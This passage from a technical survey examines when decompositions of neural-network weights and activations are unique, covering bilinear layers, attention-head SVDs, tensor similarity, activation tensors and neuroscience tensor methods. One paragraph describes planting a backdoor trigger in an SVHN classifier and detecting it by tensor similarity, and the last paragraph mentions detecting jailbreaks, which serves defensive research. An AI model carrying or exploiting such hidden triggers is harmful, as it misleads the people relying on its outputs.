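where only the diagonal matrix Dₖ changes from digit to digit. This is a CP decomposition, so the columns of V can be at any angle to each other, and the Jennrich–Harshman theorem makes them essentially unique if its conditions hold. In the example with two planted targets, a second output that weighted t₁ and t₂ differently would be enough to recover both.

For an MNIST model with 300 embedding dimensions, the theorem could certify up to 300 shared vectors. The model in the earlier paper also has 300 hidden units, each with two input vectors, but the condition of independent blocks covers at most 150 of them. The dimension count that gave 42,298 units at width 512 guarantees generic uniqueness for at most 133 units here, because the model has only ten outputs. The function has enough coefficients for 742 units, so uniqueness at 300 is plausible but unproved.

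No published study appears to fit a joint CP decomposition to several outputs of a trained bilinear layer and test whether the parts are unique. Tarasov and colleagues note that researchers often impose orthogonality, sparsity or non-negativity to stabilise CP fits, which would again add a rule to the decomposition. Pearce and colleagues suggest sparse dictionary learning on the weight tensor to avoid orthogonality.

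In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) kept orthogonality but extended the higher-order SVD to several layers. They trained three stacked bilinear layers on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Their algorithm starts at the input, making each layer orthonormal and moving what is left over into the next. It then goes back from the output to find the directions in each hidden space that contribute most to the whole network.

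An SVD of each layer by itself showed little low-rank structure, with effective dimensions between 83 and 229. The method of Dooms and colleagues gave effective dimensions between 2 and 13, and they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear. Their method removes the arbitrary choice of basis between layers, which an SVD of a single layer cannot do. It still returns orthogonal directions, so its results are better evidence for how many dimensions the network uses than for what each one represents.

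### Comparing whole functions without choosing parts

Some questions about a network do not require a decomposition at all. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed tensor similarity to measure how closely two networks agree. They symmetrise the weight tensors of both networks and compute the cosine between them, treating each tensor as one long vector:

similarity = ⟨T, T′⟩ / (‖T‖ ‖T′‖)

The tensor similarity of two single bilinear layers is 1 exactly when their functions are equal up to a positive factor. For example, the two layers in the section on bilinear layers that both compute (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂) have similarity 1, even though their units are entirely different. Tensor similarity can therefore show whether two layers compute the same function up to a positive factor, but not which units they use.

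The experiments use a weighted version of this cosine, which equals the similarity of the two networks' outputs averaged over all Gaussian inputs. For a single output with interaction matrices Q and Q′, the average product of the outputs is

2 tr(QQ′) + tr(Q) tr(Q′)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the comparison needs no sampling.

Fully symmetrising a deeper network would require building the enormous tensor of the whole network, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to scale, but a lower value no longer proves that their functions differ. For example, the two-layer networks described earlier both compute ((x₁² + x₂²)², (x₁² − x₂²)²) but square different quantities in their first layers. With layer-by-layer symmetrisation, their unweighted similarity is only 4/√96,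 or about 0.41.

The most practical test involved a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued training a one-layer SVHN classifier on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond added and were labelled 9. The backdoor then worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images remained at 81%. They measured how much more similar checkpoints were within each training phase than across the two phases. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for directly compared weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity. It rose to 0.43 when they compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9. It was 0.62 for outputs on images with the trigger, but that comparison requires knowing the trigger.

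In another SVHN experiment, they removed the digit 9 from the training data and later restored it, and the tensor changed mainly in the part for 9. They also trained a bilinear layer on addition modulo 113. It first memorised the training examples and then abruptly began to solve new ones, but tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing well after that. The frequencies the layer used to represent numbers also settled only near the end of training.

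The language-model test used a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, no MLPs, and attention that multiplies two sets of scores instead of using a softmax. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not identify which mechanisms changed between phases, and they say their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to components.

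Averaging over Gaussian inputs can also give weight to differences that never matter in practice. In a toy task, networks had to find the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the actual outputs. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10 and so was almost never the answer. Many weights therefore had little effect on the result.

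### Bilinear models and deployed gated layers

Bilinear layers have performed only slightly worse than SwiGLU and ReLU layers in the models that researchers have tried. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on the same amount of text. The bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the SwiGLU version, which matched the bilinear version's loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU. On SVHN, Dooms and colleagues found that bilinear networks with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks. All of these models were far smaller than current frontier systems.

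A SwiGLU unit computes (w·x) · swish(v·x), where swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). When v·x is large and positive, this is almost the bilinear product (w·x)(v·x), but when v·x is large and negative, it is close to zero. A bilinear unit without biases gives the same output for x and −x, and a gated unit generally does not. Near zero, the gated unit equals

½(w·x)(v·x) + ¼(w·x)(v·x)² + …

with further terms of higher degree. No single interaction matrix describes it, and no finite weight tensor captures its function on all inputs. The eigenvectors, the uniqueness theorems for bilinear layers and tensor similarity therefore do not apply directly to the gated layers in deployed models.

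Researchers can also convert a gated model into a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens while gradually making its gates linear. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers can decompose the converted model's bilinear layers, but its parts may differ from those of the original, because models with similar losses may compute their answers differently.

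## Experiments on trained attention heads

Researchers have to convert a gated MLP before they can describe it with one weight tensor, but an ordinary attention head already has two matrices that they can decompose. Most studies take a singular value decomposition of one matrix at a time. For a QK matrix A in a head of size 64, it gives

A = σ₁ u₁⊗v₁ + … + σ₆₄ u₆₄⊗v₆₄

where the u's are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. The score between tokens i and j then splits into 64 contributions:

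xᵢᵀAxⱼ = Σ σₖ (uₖ·xᵢ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

Each contribution compares one direction in the attending token with one direction in the token it attends to. For an OV matrix, vₖ is a direction the head reads and uₖ is the direction it writes in response.

### When singular vectors are unique

If the non-zero singular values all differ, each pair uₖ, vₖ is unique, except that both vectors can change sign together. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate the two u's and the two v's by the same angle without changing A. Exact ties are unlikely after training, but when two singular values are close, a small change in A can rotate their singular vectors a lot. For example, if A is diagonal with entries 5.00 and 4.95, adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries changes A by only 1% but rotates the singular vectors by 32 degrees.

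This uniqueness also relies on orthogonality, so singular vectors depend on the coordinates of the token vectors, just as the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer do. For example, the top singular vector of the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) weights both coordinates equally. If we measure the first coordinate in units half as large, its weight in the new top singular vector is only 42% of the second coordinate's, even after we convert back to the old units. The choice of coordinates arises in practice because LayerNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale before the vector enters the head. A researcher can absorb that scale into A or leave it out, and the two options give different singular vectors for the same head.

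A theorem by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, shows how this affects the search for features. They consider token vectors that are sums of features, and a head trained to attend when the feature x₁ is present in one token and y₁ in the other. After training, A has rank one, and its left singular vector points along

(XXᵀ)⁻¹ x₁

where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the attending token. This is the direction of x₁ if the features are spread evenly in all directions, because XXᵀ is then a multiple of the identity. Otherwise the singular vector also depends on features that the head ignores.

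In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, Franco and colleagues trained a head to attend to 20 pairs of features, and all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. It helped that the features could move during training, and those that mattered to the head became orthogonal. It also helped that the target strengths were all different, ranging from 26 to 7, because equal strengths would have made tied singular values more likely. In another experiment, they froze the features and made them about as unevenly spread as sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, but a cosine of 0.75 is still an angle of 41 degrees.

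In trained language models, Franco and colleagues could test only a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, a few of the 64 contributions should account for most of the difference between that token's score and the scores of other tokens. They used indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". By the end of training, one to four contributions typically accounted for most of the difference in the relevant heads of Pythia-160M. The largest contributions often came from small singular values, so a few large singular values do not explain the result.

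As a control, they randomly rotated the u's and v's but kept the singular values, and the sparsity disappeared. This is good evidence that training aligned the singular vectors with something in the token vectors. But the rotation also changes the matrix, and therefore the head's scores, so testing uniqueness would require comparing the SVD with another split of the same A. Multiplying each uₖ and vₖ by √σₖ and then mixing both sets with the same 64×64 rotation gives 64 other contributions that add up to the same scores. If the singular vectors gave sparser contributions than these alternatives, that would be a reason to prefer the SVD, although some other split might be sparser still.

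### Singular directions read as functions

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) treat each singular direction as a potential separate function of a head. They studied GPT-2 Small and first absorbed the biases into augmented matrices by appending a constant 1 to every token vector. The size of that constant is another arbitrary scale. Appending 10 instead and shrinking the bias entries to match would leave the head's output unchanged but alter its singular vectors.

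They then gave every singular direction in the attention heads and MLPs a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many directions as possible. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun that matches a name, and completing a year so that it is later than one mentioned before it. KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original ones, and is 0 when they are the same.

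| Task | Directions switched off | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not applicable |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

The selected directions gave a much lower KL divergence than the directions with the largest singular values or a random baseline. This supports the choice of subspace more than the choice of individual vectors. If a mask keeps some directions fully and removes the rest, the masked matrix is the projection of A onto the span of the kept u's. Any other basis of that span gives the same masked matrix and predictions, so only mask values strictly between 0 and 1 can distinguish the individual directions.

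Ahmad and colleagues also interpret single directions in head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work described as copying names. The top direction favours the first token of the text. The 7th direction contributes +3.52 on average for names and objects and −4.44 for action words, and the 28th responds strongly to names. These descriptions fit the measurements, but mixtures of the 7th and 28th directions would probably also respond to names and might suggest different functions.

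In their most direct intervention, they selected OV directions that push the output towards pronouns such as "he" or "her". On prompts that called for "he", they replaced the activation along each direction with its average on prompts that called for "she", and vice versa. This turned 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions into "he". Doubling the strength of the edited directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%. Reversing every prediction took a fivefold increase, which is unnaturally strong, but the directions clearly affect the choice of pronoun.

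Here too, part of the edit does not depend on the basis. Two of the directions that favour "her" and "she" belong to the same head. Replacing both activations with their averages moves the head's input within the plane they span, and we could make the same change using any other pair of orthogonal directions in that plane. The experiment therefore can't show that the head has two separate feminine functions. Interpreting a direction by its output words alone can also mislead. One direction with a very large singular value favours "herself" and "her", but its average activation was 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts, so it hardly distinguished them.

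Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions and that their masks can't adjust the directions themselves.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses singular directions to trace why a head attends to a token in one prompt. Its method, ACC++, splits the token's vector into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction. It estimates how much each projection contributes to the attention weight, then removes projections in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. ACC++ reports the removed projections as signals and traces them back through the model to build a circuit.

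The circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small had 85 nodes and 154 connections on average, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B used a single singular direction. One language model then described each signal from the texts that activated it most, and another judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The descriptions passed a statistical test of this for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The judge's median accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so many of the descriptions that passed were probably rough.

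Removing or strengthening the signals changed IOI performance more than doing the same with random signals. This control tests whether the method found important signals, but not whether singular vectors were the right basis. Any orthonormal basis of the 64-dimensional space that a head reads would also account exactly for its scores. Running ACC++ with a rotated basis would show whether singular vectors give fewer signals or clearer descriptions. Most signals use one direction, but this is only moderate evidence for alignment, because the method removes one direction at a time and stops as soon as attention is low enough.

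Its comparisons between prompts depend less on the basis, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in every orthonormal basis. The basis may still affect which signals the method selects. In GPT-2, the circuits formed two groups according to which of the two names came first, and head 9 of layer 9 received very different input in the two groups.

In models with rotary positions, ACC++ moves the rotations into the token vectors, so each head needs only one SVD, of its matrix at distance zero. The method does not use the slices at other distances, even though those slices can make the planes of a rotary head unique without any orthogonality rule.

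### Subspaces for planted and chosen features

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a feature and look for the part of an attention head that compares it. They first tested the method on heads for which the answer was known. Each input had 16 items, each with a label and two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂. A separate query token contained the values of z₁ and z₂ for one item, and the head had to attend to that item and output its label. Fixed random matrices turned the variables into token vectors of length 32, using E₁ and E₂ for the query token and F₁ and F₂ for the items.

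The method pairs each query with two keys that have the same value of z₂. One key matches the query on z₁ and the other does not. Averaging the matrix qkᵀ over many matching pairs, doing the same for the mismatched pairs and subtracting the results cancels the contribution of z₂. Ignoring noise, the difference is proportional to

(W_Q E₁)(W_K F₁)ᵀ

The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of this matrix's squared norm is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for z₁. The corresponding singular vectors span the subspaces for z₁ in the queries and keys.

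Lee and colleagues trained heads of size 8 and 16 on variables with 2 to 12 dimensions. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as both variables fitted into the head together. When they did not fit, the head compressed them into overlapping directions, and the estimates failed. To test the recovered subspaces, the researchers swapped the parts of the keys that lay in them between the correct item and another one. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the other item, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

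The result identifies a subspace but not the directions within it. The contrast matrix is the product of E₁ and F₁ᵀ, and a change of basis can be inserted between them without changing the product. The singular vectors need not match the planted directions, because they are orthogonal by construction and the planted directions may not be. The intervention cannot identify the directions either, because its projection is the same for every basis of the subspace.

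Additional information can sometimes determine the directions. In one version of the task, the entries of z₁ were independent and equal to 1 or −1. When z₁ had three entries, the projected keys clustered at the corners of a cube, whose edges show the directions of the planted coordinates. Independent component analysis could find those coordinates, but it would fail in the other version, where the variables were Gaussian and no direction could be distinguished from the others.

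Lee and colleagues found that in heads with enough capacity, each planted coordinate in the query interacted mainly with the same coordinate in the key. They concluded that the head had split the variable into independent components. This does not follow for Gaussian variables if the interactions are equally strong, because the matrix of interactions is then a multiple of the identity, which is the same in every rotated set of coordinates.

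They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, where some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Using 2,000 prompts, they computed a contrast for each of five categories, and each contrast had rank one. A one-dimensional subspace identifies a direction without an added rule, but the direction depends on the contrast, so comparing fruits only with animals, for example, might give a different one. Swapping two keys' components in the combined five-dimensional subspace shifted attention towards an item from another category far more than swapping their components in a random subspace did. Some of the attention did not shift, so the heads also used something outside the five-dimensional subspace.

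Another experiment asked the model which of nine boxes contained an object. One subspace, usually with two or three dimensions, encoded the position of the object–box pair in the list. Another, usually with nine or ten, encoded which object the question was about. Exchanging the parts in only one subspace moved some of the attention, and exchanging the parts in both moved most of it. The category and box interventions were also run on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

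When Lee and colleagues divided a head's scores between the two subspaces, they removed the position subspace from the query first. They point out that if the subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one comes first. The head's weight symmetries also matter because they can change its internal basis. The exact rank of a contrast does not depend on that basis, but the 99% cutoff and the orthogonal projection do, because both use lengths and angles in it.

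### Rank-one parts selected by the inputs that need them

Another way to choose between splits of a matrix is to count the parts active on each input. The matrix M above can be split exactly into one part for each input coordinate, or into one part for the coordinates' average and one for their difference. If every input has the form (t, 0) or (0, t), the split by coordinate uses only one part per input, while the other uses both. If every input has the form (t, t) or (t, −t), the split into average and difference is sparser. A preference for few active parts can therefore determine the split when the weights alone cannot, but the result depends on the data as well as the matrix.

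Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply this idea to pretrained language models. They approximate the output of a weight matrix W on an input x by

Wx ≈ Σ g_c (v_c·x) u_c

Each component c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, and its gate g_c is 1 if the component is needed for that input and 0 otherwise. There are far more components than dimensions, but training allows only about 32 to be active per token. A decoder must also be able to reconstruct the model's token vectors from the values that open the gates, which ties each component to a feature in the activations.

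For a given input, the active components add up to a matrix with the same form as a slice in a CP decomposition, since every input shares the same vectors and only the gates change. But Kruskal's theorem does not apply, because the data contain only x and Wx, not the slices, and the training procedure determines the gates.

The components don't have to add up to W either. If inputs of all four forms occur in the example above, a method could keep all four parts and use one for each input. Every output would be exact, but the parts would add up to 2M. VPD, an earlier method, includes a penalty to keep the sum close to W. It also trains for the model's predictions to stay nearly the same when unneeded components are removed. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements after tests gave mixed or negative results. Their method therefore gives a sparse account of what W does on the training data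 more than a decomposition of W itself.

They tested it with 36,864 components on the output matrix of an attention layer in Qwen-3-8B, which combines the results of all the layer's heads. They gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It picked correctly 57% of the time, compared with 22% for VPD's components and 20% for guessing. The score was 60% for a variant that Cao and colleagues call PD Transcoder, in which a component's own reading v_c·x controls its gate and the components don't have to reconstruct the token vectors.

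The two methods also scored about equally, 0.61 and 0.64, on whether a component's effects matched its apparent meaning. In an editing test, the researchers removed the components that most affected a target feature and divided the change in that feature by the change in all the others, which gave ratios of 0.053 and 0.050. The first method looked much better relative to removing random components, at 6.7 times that baseline against 2.5 times for the second. Since the ratios themselves were nearly equal, most of that gap came from the baselines.

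These scores measure each set of components separately, so they don't show whether the two sets are the same. If they differ, the matrix has at least two sparse decompositions that score equally well on most of these measures. Sparsity and data narrow the possible decompositions, but a high interpretability score is not evidence that the decomposition is unique.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, with 6,144 components each, and looked for the known indirect object identification (IOI) mechanism. They removed one query component and one key component from the weights of head 6 in layer 8, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, and the head's characteristic attention largely disappeared. The pair therefore matters for the head's behaviour, but a different decomposition might yield another pair that works as well. It is also uncertain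 whether the components have the right level of detail. One component in another head responded to any token that follows a name, although the researchers had expected one specific to the name in the prompt.

### Several heads at once

A joint Tucker decomposition gives all the heads in a layer the same two sets of directions, and each head h its own small core matrix G_h:

A_h = U G_h Wᵀ

A Tucker decomposition of the smallest possible size identifies the subspaces that the heads share but leaves the columns of U and W and the entries of the cores arbitrary. With twelve heads of size 64 and token vectors of length 768, the heads generically span the whole space, so an exact decomposition doesn't reduce the dimension. A smaller decomposition is an approximation and must be shown to preserve the model's behaviour.

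Stacking the query matrices, with the 64 internal coordinates of each head as a mode, gives a result that depends on the arbitrary basis inside every head. Stacking QK matrices avoids this. If some choice of bases for the shared subspaces also made all the cores diagonal, the stack would have the CP form, and researchers could then use the Jennrich–Harshman conditions to establish whether the individual directions are unique.

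## Studies of tensors built from activations

A stack of QK matrices has only as many slices as the layer has heads, but a researcher can record activations under as many conditions as seem useful and choose conditions that suit the decomposition. The CP form requires each component to keep the same profile over tokens and the same direction over neurons in every condition, with only its strength changing. By the Jennrich–Harshman theorem, the components are unique if the token profiles and the neuron directions are each linearly independent and no two components have strengths that are proportional across conditions.

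### What the third mode has to do

Suppose we record two neurons on two tokens, and the activations come from two components. One occurs only on the first token and has the direction (2, 1). The other occurs equally on both tokens and has the direction (1, 3). With one row per token, condition 1 gives

X₁ = (1, 0)⊗(2, 1) + (1, 1)⊗(1, 3) = [[3, 4], [1, 3]]

In condition 2, the first component stays the same and the second becomes three times as strong:

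X₂ = (1, 0)⊗(2, 1) + 3 (1, 1)⊗(1, 3) = [[5, 10], [3, 9]]

We can now cancel either component by mixing the two conditions:

X₂ − X₁ = [[2, 6], [2, 6]] = 2 (1, 1)⊗(1, 3)

3X₁ − X₂ = [[4, 2], [0, 0]] = 2 (1, 0)⊗(2, 1)

The only rank-one mixtures of X₁ and X₂ are these two and their nonzero multiples. Any pair of components that produces X₁ and X₂ also has rank-one mixtures that cancel one component and leave the other, so it must be the same pair.

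If both components double in condition 2, then X₂ = 2X₁ and every mixture of the two matrices is a multiple of X₁. The problem reduces to splitting X₁ alone, which also equals (1, 0)⊗(3, 4) + (0, 1)⊗(1, 3). This split has one component per token, and one of its directions, (3, 4), is the sum of the two original directions. Recording more tokens, neurons or conditions doesn't make the split unique if the ratio of the two components' strengths is the same in every condition.

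Components that don't change also keep the same ratio to each other. If a researcher varies only one word of a prompt, the unaffected components merge into a single block, and the decomposition can separate only components that respond to the change in different ways.

A ratio that barely changes is not much better. If the second component becomes only 5% stronger, the first row of X₂ − X₁ is (0.05, 0.15), and an error of 0.05 in its first entry turns the estimated direction by 15 degrees. A network's activations contain almost no measurement noise, but any part of them that doesn't fit the CP form has the same effect.

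### Layers, checkpoints and prompts

Layers are a plausible third mode for a transformer's token vectors because skip connections preserve what a layer writes until a later layer cancels it, so a direction can persist through much of the network. But all components that layer 5 writes and no later layer changes have the same pattern across layers, with zero strength before layer 5 and constant strength afterwards, so the data determine only their sum.

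A later layer can also rewrite the same information in a new direction, and attention can copy it to other tokens, which changes the token profile. *Knowledge-guided Pattern Discovery via Coupled Tensor Factorizations* (2026) describes PARAFAC2 as a way to give each subject separate time profiles. The same method could give each layer its own directions, but the overlaps between those directions would have to stay the same from layer to layer. Hidden MLP neurons don't suit the CP form, since neuron 17 in one layer has no relation to neuron 17 in the next. PARAFAC2 doesn't need the neurons to correspond, but its condition on the overlaps would still apply.

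Checkpoints from one training run share their coordinates, and components that form at different times have different strength profiles, as uniqueness requires. But the components' directions may rotate while they form, so the CP form is more credible late in training than early. Separate runs start from different random weights, so their neurons don't correspond.

Fixed directions are most plausible when the tensor stacks activations from different prompts, because the weights are the same for every prompt and later layers always read the same directions. Fixed token profiles are less plausible unless the prompts share a template, as the IOI sentences do, so that their positions match. In ordinary text, a negation can occur anywhere, so no fixed profile over positions describes it.

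### Tensor component analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists stack recordings from animals in a similar way, with neurons, time within a trial, and trials as the three modes. Alex Williams and colleagues presented CP to the field in 2018 as tensor component analysis (TCA), and tested it on an artificial network and on recordings from mice and monkeys. Each TCA component has a fixed pattern over neurons and a fixed time course, and only its strength changes from trial to trial, for instance as the animal learns.

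Researchers who use TCA often compare fits from different random starts. *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases*, a study of rats making risky choices, looked for the largest number of components at which successive fits were more than 90% similar on average. That number was one or two for nearly all recording sessions, and the researchers then fitted a single component to every session. A single rank-one term is always unique, even in a matrix, so uniqueness here did not depend on the tensor's third mode. Because the researchers chose the number of components so that the fits would agree, the agreement is not separate evidence that the components are right.

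Whether neurons keep fixed weights seems to depend on the brain area. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compared the modes of several recordings to find the one with the simplest structure, meaning the fewest degrees of freedom. The neuron mode was simplest in every data set from the primary visual cortex, and the condition mode was simplest in every data set from the primary motor cortex. A possible reason, suggested by idealised linear models, is that structure is simplest across neurons when the responses reflect external variables, and simplest across conditions when they reflect the population's own dynamics.

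A similar comparison would be a quick first step for an activation tensor. The researcher could flatten the tensor along each mode and count the large singular values of each resulting matrix. If the neuron mode has many more of them than the condition mode, a model with a few fixed directions will probably miss much of the activity.

### Components whose weights drift

TCA fits poorly when a component's neurons change during an experiment. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* (Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, 2024) relaxes the model by requiring only one fixed vector per component. Its method, sliceTCA, multiplies that vector by a full matrix, or slice, that covers the other two modes. A component can have fixed neuron weights, a fixed time course or fixed trial strengths, and one fit can combine all three types. A component with a fixed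 time course can have different neuron weights on every trial, which allows for drift.

In a simulated test, 80 neurons received a sensory input whose weights changed through learning and a second input with fixed weights, over 100 trials of 90 time points. SliceTCA recovered the two inputs as two components, while TCA and principal component analysis needed many more. In recordings from the cerebellum and premotor cortex of mice, six sliceTCA components fitted held-out data as well as 18 TCA components did.

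These counts make sliceTCA look better than it should, because each of its components has many more free parameters. Another of their data sets, from a monkey's motor cortex, has 182 neurons, 150 time points and 511 trials. A TCA component for that tensor has 841 free parameters, whereas a sliceTCA component with one strength per trial has 27,810.

The extra freedom also costs uniqueness. If all components are of the same type, sliceTCA is an ordinary matrix factorization, and any invertible matrix can mix them. Components of different types can also exchange material. Let one component have fixed neuron weights uₙ and a slice Vₜₖ over time and trials, and let another have a fixed time course vₜ and a slice Uₙₖ over neurons and trials. Then for every vector z over trials,

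uₙVₜₖ + vₜUₙₖ = uₙ(Vₜₖ − vₜzₖ) + vₜ(Uₙₖ + uₙzₖ)

If z rises steadily over the session, this exchange can add a learning trend to one component and subtract it from the other. A reported increase in a component's strength with practice may therefore result from an arbitrary choice of z.

Pellegrino and colleagues remove both kinds of freedom after the fit. They first choose the exchange that minimises the sum of squared entries in the three partial sums, one for each type of component. Then they make the components of each type orthogonal and order them by how much variance they explain. They prove that the result is unique under weak conditions if each step has a unique optimum, and fits from different random starts agreed once they had applied both steps. But they stress that users can choose other criteria, which would give different components for the same fit. They have therefore proved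 that the procedure gives one answer, as an SVD does, but not that these components are the brain's own.

The procedure doesn't apply when the components have to be non-negative, as they did in the monkey analysis. One component in that analysis had a fixed time course that peaked about 100 milliseconds before movement. Its activity just before movement predicted the target of the reach with an R² of 0.95 for straight reaches and 0.91 for curved ones. This is strong evidence that the component contains information about the coming movement, but a component partly mixed with the others might also predict the target.

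### Several contexts instead of one

In causal discovery, researchers try to work out from data which variables affect which others. Ouyang, Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery*, prove that data from several contexts can determine this when data from one context cannot. In one of their examples, x₁ is noise with variance 1, and x₂ is 2x₁ plus further noise with variance 1. In an alternative model, x₂ affects x₁ instead: x₂ has variance 5, and x₁ is ⅖x₂ plus noise with variance ⅕. Both models give the covariance matrix [[1, 2], [2, 5]], so no amount of data on variances and correlations alone can distinguish them.

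The inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, shows where the ambiguity comes from. In a linear model with uncorrelated noise, it is a sum of one rank-one term per variable. The term's vector has a 1 for the variable itself and the negative weights of its direct causes, and its strength is one divided by the noise variance. The two accounts give

(1, 0)⊗(1, 0) + (−2, 1)⊗(−2, 1)

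5 (1, −⅖)⊗(1, −⅖) + ⅕ (0, 1)⊗(0, 1)

and both sums equal [[5, −2], [−2, 1]]. This is the familiar problem of splitting a single matrix.

If an experimenter intervenes on x₂, cutting it off from any causes and setting it at random, only the term for x₂ changes. Ouyang and colleagues show how to subtract the new term. This leaves the term for x₁, which is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] on the first account and [[5, −2], [−2, ⅘]] on the second. Stacking this matrix with the original one gives a tensor in which x₁ has strengths (1, 1) and x₂ has strengths (1, 0), up to scale. These strengths are not proportional, and the vectors for the variables are always independent, so the decomposition is unique by Kruskal's theorem.

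The general theorem requires that no two variables have the same pattern of interventions across the contexts. If two do, the direction of an arrow between them can remain undetermined. For p variables, one context without interventions and ⌈log₂ p⌉ contexts with them are enough, so a thousand variables need ten sets of interventions. The proof also assumes that the causal relations are linear and contain no loops, that the noise terms are uncorrelated, and that the experimenter knows which variables each intervention affects.

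A researcher already knows the causal order of a network's layers, so the condition on patterns is more useful here than the theorem. Components that are either on or off have 1,023 possible patterns over ten conditions, excluding the one that is always off. Ten well-chosen conditions could therefore separate up to 1,023 components if the token profiles and directions are independent. In practice, components with similar patterns are hard to separate. If one component is on in all ten conditions and another is on in all but the last, their profiles are only 18 degrees apart. Ouyang and colleagues found full tensor decomposition numerically unstable because most variables are unaffected by most interventions, which makes their patterns similar. Their algorithm instead uses the known patterns to find the variables one at a time.

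Covariances are also a way to use contexts whose tokens don't match, such as legal texts, poems and computer code. Suppose the same feature directions, the columns of B, occur in every context and their strengths are uncorrelated within each one. The covariance matrix of the activations in context k is then

Σₖ = B Dₖ Bᵀ

where Dₖ holds the variances of the strengths. This is again the CP form, and if the directions are independent, it determines them as long as no two features' variances change in proportion. Unlike independent component analysis, it works for Gaussian features too. The doubtful assumption is that features are uncorrelated within each context, since a legal text that mentions a court will often mention a judge as well.

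### A tensor for one input

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, take a different route to a tensor, which doesn't involve stacking recordings. For one input, they describe the whole transformer as a linear map from its input vectors to its output vectors:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ

Each matrix Tᵢⱼ describes how token j contributes to output i. Together these matrices form a tensor with four modes, two for tokens and two for the entries of their vectors.

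To build the tensor, Atad and colleagues freeze everything in the network that depends on the input. They treat the attention weights and the standard deviations in LayerNorm as constants, and replace an activation function φ with multiplication by the number φ(z)/z. Every layer is then linear, so they can multiply the layers together. For 100 tokens of width 768, the tensor has about 5.9 billion entries. To make it readable, they also reduce each matrix Tᵢⱼ to a single number, such as its norm, which gives a map of how strongly each token affects every other token. They report that the method reflects the model's behaviour better than earlier ways of combining attention maps.

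The tensor is exact for its input, but it describes the combined effect of all layers, and computing it doesn't identify any parts. As with the factors of a matrix, we can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers without changing the tensor, so it doesn't determine what each layer contributed. A CP decomposition of the tensor might well be unique, since the tensor has four modes. But the token profiles in that decomposition would depend on the input's attention weights, so another sentence would give different profiles.

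The linear map also depends on how one freezes the network. At z = 1, the swish function φ(z) equals 0.731. Fixing the ratio φ(z)/z at its value there gives the linear function 0.731z, while the tangent is 0.928z − 0.197. Both match swish at z = 1, but they divide its value differently between the input and a constant. A component found in such a tensor could therefore result from the choice of linearisation, and a researcher should check that it also appears under a different one.

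### Uniqueness in language-model activations

There seem to be very few CP or PARAFAC2 studies of language-model activations, and hardly any that test uniqueness. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) applies CP to internal representations to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. CP was chosen for its simplicity and interpretability.

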